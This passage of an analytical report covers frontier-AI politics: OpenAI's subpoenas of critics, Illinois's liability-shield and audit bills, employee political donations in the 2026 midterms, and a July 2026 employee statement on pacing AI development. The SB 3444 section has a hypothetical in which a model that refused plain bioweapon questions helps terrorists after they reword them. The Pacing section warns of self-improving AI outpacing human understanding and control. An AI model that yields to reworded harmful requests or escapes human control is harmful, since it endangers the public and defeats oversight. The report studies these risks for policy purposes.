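Kwon gave the company's explanation the same day. He wrote that subpoenas were routine in litigation, that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with a competitor. He also published the list of documents OpenAI had demanded, which includes all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is very critical of the company, reproduces the list. When asked about the demand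 for "all" documents and communications, Kwon said the word was standard language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate and narrow.

Encode's brief gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about Musk, but not to ask for Encode's messages about SB 53 that had nothing to do with him. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so the wording does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, whose founder said it had no part in the Musk case. Kwon answered that the group had campaigned on Musk's side against OpenAI's restructuring, and that its subpoena did not mention SB 53.

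Achiam's objection is a clear case of a senior employee publicly criticizing his company, at what he thought was some risk to himself. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because he did not call for a stricter law or say that OpenAI should have endorsed SB 53. Treating critics better would have done little harm to the company's business. His job was also not quite safety research.

His remark about his career is more useful for understanding why other employees might stay silent. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had told its staff they were free to disagree with the company about regulation, as some had over SB 1047. If so, Achiam had permission to disagree in public about a bill, yet he still thought criticizing the company's tactics might damage his career. A less senior researcher would probably have felt more at risk.

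Other employees may not have known about the subpoenas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about them.

The subpoenas may also have made it harder for staff to advise legislators through outside groups. Calvin said that OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. An OpenAI employee thinking of helping a nonprofit with the next bill now had to consider that the company's lawyers might ask for the correspondence.

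## Illinois in 2026: a bill to limit liability and a bill to require audits

In the spring of 2026 the Illinois legislature considered two bills on frontier AI. SB 3444 would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters. SB 315 required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had removed from their own bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April, but by mid-May it had disowned the liability shield and endorsed SB 315.

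### What SB 3444 offered developers

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power. It had no revenue threshold to exempt small companies, but they had little need for one because the bill offered developers protection from liability and gave them almost no duties.

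The liability shield applied to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

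A developer qualified for the liability limit if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its risk assessments. Nobody outside the company had to check either document. The developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably expect the model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

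A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, Lehane had asked California to accept much the same substitutes, which would have excused OpenAI from most of a state safety law. In Illinois, they would have helped protect the company from lawsuits.

### A hypothetical attack

Suppose a company spends $300 million on computing power to train a model. In its protocol, the company promises to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The testers ask some obvious questions, the model refuses to answer, and the company releases the model with a report describing the test. A competent tester would also have tried rewording the questions. A year later, terrorists reword them, make a pathogen with the model's help and kill 150 people in Chicago. The victims'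 families sue the company for negligence.

The bill covers the developer because the model cost more than $100 million to train. The attack counts as a critical harm because it killed more than 100 people with a biological weapon. The company was careless but probably not reckless, since recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk and the company did not know its model was dangerous. It also followed its protocol and published its report. The families would probably lose, no matter how poor the tests were.

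Small changes to the facts could change the result.

| Change to the facts | Likely result under SB 3444 |
|---|---|
| The attack kills 90 people, injures nobody else and does little property damage | No shield, because the harm is too small |
| The company skipped a test that its protocol promised | No shield |
| A safety researcher warned in writing that the model could help make pathogens, and executives released it anyway | A court might call the company reckless and refuse the shield |
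| The company broke a promise to watch for misuse after release | Unclear, because the bill mentions following the protocol only before release |

Without the shield, the families would still have to prove that the company's negligence contributed to the deaths. But it is odd that the bill would have let them try after an attack that killed 90 people but not after one that killed 150. The bill would also have made a safety researcher's written warning very valuable to the families, which might have led executives to discourage such warnings.

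In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are not usually judged by whether they acted intentionally or recklessly. The nuclear industry also has special rules for disasters, but they are much better for victims. Nuclear companies are liable whatever their intent, and they pay into insurance pools, which covered about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident (PPC Land, 2026). SB 3444 set up no fund for victims, so people harmed in a terrorist attack could have been left with only a claim against the terrorists.

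### What SB 315 requires

SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mostly follows SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. It uses their thresholds, including $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties, and like them requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

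The main addition is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor with relevant expertise and give it access to unredacted documents. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

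The auditor checks whether a company has kept its promises, but does not have to judge whether those promises were good enough. In the hypothetical attack, an auditor might confirm that the company ran every test in its framework without objecting that the tests were too easy. The company also chooses its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. SB 1047's auditors would have had a harder job, since Anthropic expected them to check whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

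Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois protects the same kind of risk staff as California does and lets them use the attorney general's existing hotline. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

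In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that another addition lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of the Illinois law only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. A weak federal testing agreement, like those that would have helped a company qualify for SB 3444's shield, would not be enough.

The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights, so the families in Chicago could still sue for negligence. If an audit had found that the company skipped its tests, the published report might help their case.

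### How OpenAI changed its position

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI" after a hearing on April 9. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", much as Kwon had in 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping AI available to people and businesses.

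Anthropic came out against the bill in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, an earlier version of SB 315 that also dealt with child safety.

OpenAI reversed its position in written testimony to the Illinois Senate in the week of May 11. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer as writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path toward national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. OpenAI now supported SB 315, as did Anthropic. A spokesperson added that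 getting legislation right was an iterative process.

The text of SB 3444 makes this explanation hard to accept. The bill set out what a developer's protocol and report had to contain for the developer to qualify for the shield, but it did not order developers to publish either document. Without the shield, there would have been almost nothing left to support. OpenAI might have seen the bill as a first draft that legislators would substantially change, but a company that had initiated the bill could have asked them to remove the shield before it testified in favor.

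SB 3444 never left committee. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) reports that the legislature passed SB 315 on May 29. No House members voted against it, and very few senators did. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 and that Anthropic sent representatives to the ceremony.

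### Objections from OpenAI's staff

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that some OpenAI employees expressed disappointment with the company's support for SB 3444, and that OpenAI dropped its support in the weeks that followed. One employee said that staff had also raised concerns with the global affairs team about some of OpenAI's policy actions and its links to the super PAC Leading the Future. The employee described a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC.

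The account of the meeting comes from this one unnamed employee. Transformer does not say how many people complained about the Illinois bill or whether they worked on safety. It quotes two researchers by name, but they were welcoming OpenAI's June 1 statement about the super PAC. The meeting may have taken place after Niedermeyer sent her testimony, in which case it could not have caused the reversal.

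If safety staff objected to the liability shield, they were disagreeing with both OpenAI's position and its commercial interest. Protection from lawsuits over a catastrophe could have saved the company billions of dollars, and any employee who owned shares would have benefited. The employees who supported SB 1047 in 2024 endorsed the whole bill, so their views on liability were unclear. Staff disappointed over SB 3444 were more likely to be objecting to the liability shield, since the bill contained little else, although some may have just been embarrassed by the bad press.

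### Why did OpenAI reverse itself?

Staff pressure is one possible reason. OpenAI might also have responded to bad publicity, given up on a bill that was unlikely to pass, or decided that SB 315 was a better way to get uniform rules across the country.

The bill's prospects were poor. In mid-April Cunningham, its sponsor, told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land. OpenAI therefore gave up little by abandoning the shield afterward. But it could have just stopped talking about the bill, and instead it repudiated the shield in writing and endorsed a stricter bill.

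Bad publicity gave OpenAI a reason to do that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported SB 315, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll asked about a complete exemption, which probably made the bill sound broader than it was, but OpenAI would have struggled to explain the difference to voters.

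OpenAI seems to have begun its retreat before the May meeting. In a statement Politico published in mid-April, the company said it wanted Illinois to have penalties similar to those in California and New York, although SB 3444 contained no such penalties. The timing fits a response to bad publicity better than one to the meeting, though employees may have complained earlier.

Lehane's explanation is that OpenAI wants a uniform standard. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he described his plan for "reverse federalism", in which big states copy one another's laws to create a national standard without Congress. He was still pursuing it in September, when OpenAI hired more state lobbyists, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). The plan helps explain why OpenAI turned to SB 315, which resembles the California and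 New York laws. But it does not explain why OpenAI changed its position, because the company had used the same argument for SB 3444 in April.

The plan also does not explain why OpenAI accepted the audits, which make Illinois different from the other two states. Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico he would have expected the company to push for a version of the bill without them. He said OpenAI had worked to weaken the California and New York laws, but he thought Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset". Lehane told Politico that relatively strong safety rules could help halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI, which suggests OpenAI accepted the audits partly to improve its reputation.

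OpenAI therefore reversed its position mostly because of bad publicity and the liability bill's poor prospects, and it chose SB 315 because it wanted uniform rules. Staff pressure may have made the company more willing to accept audits, but nobody at OpenAI has publicly said so, and the company had enough other reasons to change its mind.

### Which positions served the companies' interests?

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 served its commercial interest. The company already published a safety framework and had a very large number of users, so the bill would have given it valuable protection from liability for very little extra work.

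OpenAI made a small commercial sacrifice by supporting SB 315. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily pay an auditor, but a public report that it broke its own safety rules could hurt its sales and help people who sue it. OpenAI could have asked for the same law without audits, as Calvin expected it to. The audit requirement also does little to protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, because developers with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt.

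Opposing SB 3444 cost Anthropic very little because the bill was so unlikely to pass, though the opposition looks like a larger sacrifice because the shield would have covered Anthropic too. Suppose the shield would have been worth $500 million to Anthropic and had a 2% chance of becoming law. Even if Anthropic's opposition removed that chance entirely, the company gave up an expected $10 million, at a time when investors were reportedly about to value it at $900 billion.

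Anthropic probably got more than that in return. The dispute let it present itself as the developer willing to accept responsibility while its main competitor asked for protection. The shield might also have been worth more to OpenAI, which had more users, so blocking it could have helped Anthropic compete. SB 3261 offered Anthropic a similar advantage. According to Munis, that bill would have made developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, and OpenAI, with its huge consumer business, would probably have faced more of those claims. Anthropic supported SB 315 even though it left this liability out.

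Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield was consistent with its 2024 proposal of shared liability, but a company that cared only about its reputation could also have opposed the shield. The 2024 proposal is better evidence that Anthropic will accept liability, because SB 1047 had a real chance of becoming law.

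## Employee and executive political donations in the 2026 midterms

Most public information about staff objections in the Illinois dispute comes from one unnamed OpenAI employee. Political donations are better documented, because campaigns have to disclose who gave, how much, and where each donor works. In the 2026 elections for Congress, employees and executives of frontier developers gave millions of dollars to candidates and groups that disagreed about AI regulation.

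Donating also costs money, while signing an open letter is free, so an employee who gives a candidate $7,000 has decided that the cause is worth that much. Large donors cannot withhold their names, whereas four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter signed anonymously.

### How the money reaches a campaign

One person can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 if the candidate runs in both a primary and the general election. A political strategist quoted in Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* says that campaigns prefer these direct gifts to outside help because the candidate decides how to spend the money.

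Super PACs can accept donations of any size from people or companies, but they must name their donors and may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. Some nonprofits can spend on elections without naming their donors, and a super PAC that receives money from one of these lists only the nonprofit. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry super PACs and nonprofits of this kind ahead of the midterms.

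Leading the Future, the largest of the AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with money from tech workers, also wants stricter rules. It had raised about $742,000 by the end of June 2026, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future.

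### The split at OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. Their gifts made up about a third of everything it had raised, a share also calculated by The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of OpenAI. Some news reports give a figure of $50 million for the couple. This can mean the amount they promised Leading the Future, of which they had paid half, or their combined gifts to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, to which they had given $25 million.

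Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, paid for advertising against him in the June 23 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, checked federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for donations by OpenAI employees. Sixteen employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, an average of about $5,400 each, not far below the legal maximum. Two gave a total of $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that spent nearly $300,000 supporting him. One of those two also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, another super PAC supporting him. Seventeen OpenAI employees gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress in San Francisco.

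Few if any other OpenAI employees seem to have joined Brockman in donating to Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI*, which lists gifts from people who named the company as their employer, contains only Brockman's donation to the group. His gift accounts for $12.5 million of the $12.6 million that the list reports as "employee donations".

Management and staff at OpenAI both gave to Senator Mark Warner, who introduced a bill to regulate AI this year. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $7,000, and employees gave another $18,000.

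Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had also supported the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said before the vote that his side would "win either way".

### How much did Leading the Future spend against Bores?

Published figures for the spending include $6 million, $7.6 million and $8.2 million. Timing explains most of the difference. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, Associated Press, 2026) appeared six days before the primary. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) gave the $8.2 million figure in July, so it could include the final week. In November, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of more than $8.1 million, which agrees with Fearn's.

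Mission Local's $6 million figure is harder to explain, because its records run through June and it counted spending by the same affiliate. Mission Local may have missed some of the last advertising before the vote. The $8.2 million figure is probably the most complete.

Bores's supporters spent much more than the industry's opponents of regulation, though estimates of the amount vary. Fearn puts the total from groups that favor safeguards at over $19 million. Stan attributes about $15 million of the spending for Bores to Public First. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two big networks together. Subtracting the other network's $8.2 million would leave about $13 million for Public First.

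### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

Staff had pressed Lehane about the super PAC in May. On June 1, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

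Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. He also donated to its opponents, giving $7,000 to Bores and, according to Guardrails Alliance, $5,000 to that group.

Transformer found reasons to doubt that the separation was complete. Lehane had advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles also believed he had chosen Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter that he had four funders and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say".

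Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane had been consulted at the start but had no current involvement. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. No public filing shows a gift from OpenAI, but Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check the denial.

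Brockman weakened the "personal capacity" defense by telling WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, as Obsolete, a newsletter very critical of the company, points out. Obsolete also quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, who said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If Kasten is right, the super PAC was influencing legislators in OpenAI's name whether or not the company directed it.

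OpenAI and the Leading the Future network did not always agree. Gizmodo reported that in late May Build American AI supported Illinois's AI bill, SB 315, but criticized one of its third-party requirements. OpenAI had already endorsed the bill, including its outside audits. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor. Transformer suggests that the network was trying to satisfy both OpenAI's leaders and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who had given $25 million each and wanted less regulation.

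About ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told employees on Slack that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He said he felt terrible that Leading the Future had become such a distraction for them. The message became public only in the fall, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Guardrails Alliance attributed Brockman's change of mind to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, partly agrees. Brockman's apology supports this explanation, since it was about the effect on staff. But Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so the payment was already late when staff confronted Lehane. The employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance did not make news until July, too late to have changed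 Brockman's mind.

Researchers have this influence because they are hard to replace. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, a company can have a commercial reason to accept a costly rule, because losing staff by fighting it would hurt the business more. OpenAI itself said that the progress of its technology ultimately drives its policy positions.

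### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, its chief executive and its employees all supported the same side. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million in May, and five employees gave it $2.2 million. Forty-five employees gave Bores $254,000 directly, and one machine learning researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave Dream NYC $790,000. Thirty-four employees gave Wiener about $200,000.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. According to Sledge, Anthropic has stipulated that this money cannot go to elections. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story therefore overstated Anthropic's role by crediting it with spending $10 million to rescue Bores. The story itself attributed the spending to groups that Anthropic had partly funded.

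The restriction may have made little practical difference, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's lobbying and policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action sent nearly $10 million in the second quarter to the super PAC that spent heavily on Bores. Carson told the Associated Press that the effort had raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

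Google DeepMind's employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 of it was one software engineer's gift to Public First. Four employees gave Wiener about $19,000, at least half of it from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in July over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Turner told Mission Local that part of his concern was that no US law required developers to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents. He was recommending a law that would put a new duty on Google, and he donated money to promote it.

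The table gives the main gifts in the dispute over Bores and AI regulation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, according to OpenAI | $20 million to Public First Action, not for elections | Not reported |
| Executives | $25 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future | $1 million from Amodei to Public First | Not reported |
| Employees, to super PACs | $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, $200,000 to Dream NYC | $2.2 million to Public First, $790,000 to Dream NYC | $250,000 to Public First |
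| Employees, directly to Bores | $86,000 from 16 people | $254,000 from 45 people | Not reported separately |

### A few people gave most of the money

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000 of the $205,000 that reached Guardrails Alliance. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and $7,000 to Bores. OpenAI employees gave about $491,000 to Bores and the two super PACs, of which about 83% came from him and about $84,000 from other employees.

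Guardrails Alliance said in July that seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000. This is consistent with the $205,000, because federal filings had named only two of the seven by then. The others would be named later, and most of them had given small amounts.

Anthropic's super PAC money also comes from a few large donors. The five donors to Public First gave an average of $440,000 each, more than most employees of any company could afford. Together with Amodei's gift and the one from Google DeepMind, their donations add up to about as much as the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter.

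The direct contributions are better evidence of how widely staff hold an opinion. Nobody can give a candidate more than $7,000, so one rich donor cannot dominate the total. The $86,000 from 16 people at OpenAI is a better guide to staff opinion than the $205,000 from two people, though the 16 were less than 2% of OpenAI's staff.

### Problems with the filings

Campaigns don't have to list a donor until that person's gifts reach $200, so small donors are mostly missing from the records. The donors who are listed are richer or more committed than their colleagues. US law also bars foreign citizens who are not permanent residents from giving, which probably excludes many AI researchers.

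The employer named in a filing can be wrong. Transformer found $17,500 in donations from someone listed as an OpenAI employee who had left for Anthropic in 2024. That was almost 6% of the roughly $300,000 it had counted for OpenAI employees by the end of March. Such an error matters more than its size suggests because it makes an Anthropic employee who agrees with management look like an OpenAI employee who disagrees.

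Totals also depend on the date of the count. Transformer's list for OpenAI had eight people giving Bores a total of $50,000, and Mission Local later counted 16 giving $86,000. For Anthropic, the figure rose from $186,000 at the end of March to $254,000 at the end of June. Comparing the early figure for one company with the late figure for the other would be misleading.

Donations from DeepMind staff are also hard to separate from other Google donations, because most DeepMind staff appear in the filings as Google employees. Transformer lists $274,451 in gifts from people across Google, including gifts from several executives to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, that may have had nothing to do with AI. The list also shows one research scientist giving Bores $14,000, twice the legal limit, so it may count some gifts twice or leave out refunds.

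Job titles are often too vague to identify safety staff. "Member of Technical Staff," for example, can mean almost any kind of engineer or researcher. Still, Transformer judged that many of OpenAI's largest donors worked in areas related to safety. Two of them, Wolfe and Julie Steele, were alignment researchers, and a third, Cerón Uribe, had worked for four years on reducing the social harms of AI. The donations are therefore better evidence about safety staff than the SB 1047 statement, since most of its signers' jobs are unknown.

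### Why did they give?

Cerón Uribe told WIRED that he donated because he had become concerned that his research "will have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable. The size of his gifts makes this explanation credible.

Many donors may also have known one another or shared social circles. Transformer links much of the giving to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Many members went into AI because they already thought it was dangerous, and people posting on LessWrong, a forum popular with them, urged support for Bores and Wiener. Employees of Coefficient Giving, a funder that has ties to the movement and is Transformer's main donor, gave to the same candidates.

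The donors' concern can be sincere despite their movement ties, but those ties affect what an official can learn from it. If 16 people give after reading the same posts, they have not made 16 independent judgments. If they believed AI was dangerous before they joined OpenAI, their donations may be weak evidence of what they saw there. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, argued that the donors had "the greatest visibility into current risks". That may be true, but the filings cannot show whether inside knowledge changed anyone's mind.

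The donors may also have had a financial motive, especially at Anthropic, where employees' gifts might help the company by constraining its rivals. Vlasto of Leading the Future accused Anthropic and its investors of trying to buy Bores a seat. One of Bores's opponents called the race a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Ordinary employees are unlikely to donate in order to raise the value of their shares, because each owns so little of the company. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, about what investors thought OpenAI and Anthropic were worth in 2026. An employee with $20 million in shares owns one fifty-thousandth of it, so each dollar the employee donates would have to raise the company's value by $50,000 for the employee to break even. For an executive with $10 billion in shares, the figure is only $100. Self-interest is therefore a more plausible explanation for gifts from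 founders and large investors than for gifts from employees. But owning shares could still make employees readier to believe that what is good for their company is good for everyone.

### Why OpenAI is the better test

An Anthropic employee who gave to Public First could have acted out of concern about AI, loyalty to Amodei or hope of a higher share price. All three motives lead to the same donation, so we can't infer the motive from it. Even if Public First's supporters at Anthropic are sincere, an official would have no way to separate their judgment from their employer's interests.

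At OpenAI, an employee who wanted to please Brockman, or who thought regulation would reduce the value of the company's shares, had no reason to support Bores. Those who did support him were most likely concerned about AI, whether or not that concern came from the movement. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University who studies corporate political activity, told Mission Local that these employees were "not blindly following what their employers are doing". Li added that they had valuable skills and presumably secure jobs, which made giving easier for them than for most workers.

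Whether the employees diverged from OpenAI's position depends on the dispute over Leading the Future. If the June 1 statement is accurate, they opposed their president's private politics and not the company's. OpenAI had by then endorsed the Illinois audit bill and was presenting the RAISE Act as a possible model for federal law, so supporting the act's sponsor hardly contradicted official policy. If congressional offices were right to treat Leading the Future as representing OpenAI's leaders, the employees were donating against their employer's position.

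It is clearer that the 16 employees' donations went against their employer's commercial interests, since they gave their own money to a candidate who was likely to make its business more expensive. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded a group that spent $8.2 million trying to keep Bores out of Congress, which suggests they expected laws like his to be bad for business. Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores, blamed OpenAI itself, saying it had threatened to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. If the spending against Bores had that purpose, it was partly meant to discourage other legislators.

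## The July 2026 employee statement on slowing AI development

In *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government for help in preparing to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the request.

### What the signers asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, with AI models doing much of the work of building their successors. They saw "a real risk" that models would then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that society might need time to strengthen security and oversight, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

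The signers' only request was for the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They gave no examples, but a technical tool might be a way to check whether a company is secretly training a larger model.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, or say when a slowdown should start, who would decide, or what would happen to a developer that refused. The statement contains nothing about licenses, audits or liability, so granting the request would have cost the companies almost nothing at first.

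In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi argues that the vague wording helped attract signers with different views, since the statement asked only for preparation, used "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, called the statement "softpedaling". He objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" made a grave danger sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care.

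### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the site's list from the first day, counted 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total had reached 1,224 by the next day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 on August 2.

The table shows where the first-day signers worked. The last column uses estimates by Andrew Trask, which thezvi quotes, from slightly later that day.

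| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | Estimated share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The staff shares are rough estimates. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs, and counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which would also count mentions in the comments. The Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind, because Trask divided signers from all of Google by DeepMind's staff alone. Meta has tens of thousands of employees, so its 62 signers were well under 1% of its staff. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening.

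Many signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and four of its other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Sam Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. thezvi thought xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

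The list also includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so the total is not a count of safety staff. Many signers gave their job titles, and they include people who led safety work at all four large companies: Saachi Jain at OpenAI, Anca Dragan at Google, Summer Yue at Meta and Ethan Perez at Anthropic. Jason Wolfe, Julie Steele and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researchers who had given money to Bores or his allies, also signed.

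OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, so OpenAI researchers took little risk by signing it too. Their signatures are weaker evidence of independence than those on the 2024 statement supporting SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed. The anonymous signatures don't show that people were afraid of their employers. Dozens of the anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, where they were agreeing with their chief executive, so some presumably wanted privacy for other reasons.

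### What the companies said

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. It also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the statement and pointed to its research from the previous month on AI systems that improve themselves.

ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Google did not immediately respond when CNN asked for comment. The closest thing to a Google position was a personal manifesto that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had published two weeks earlier, though it did not commit Google. He proposed a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's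 Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

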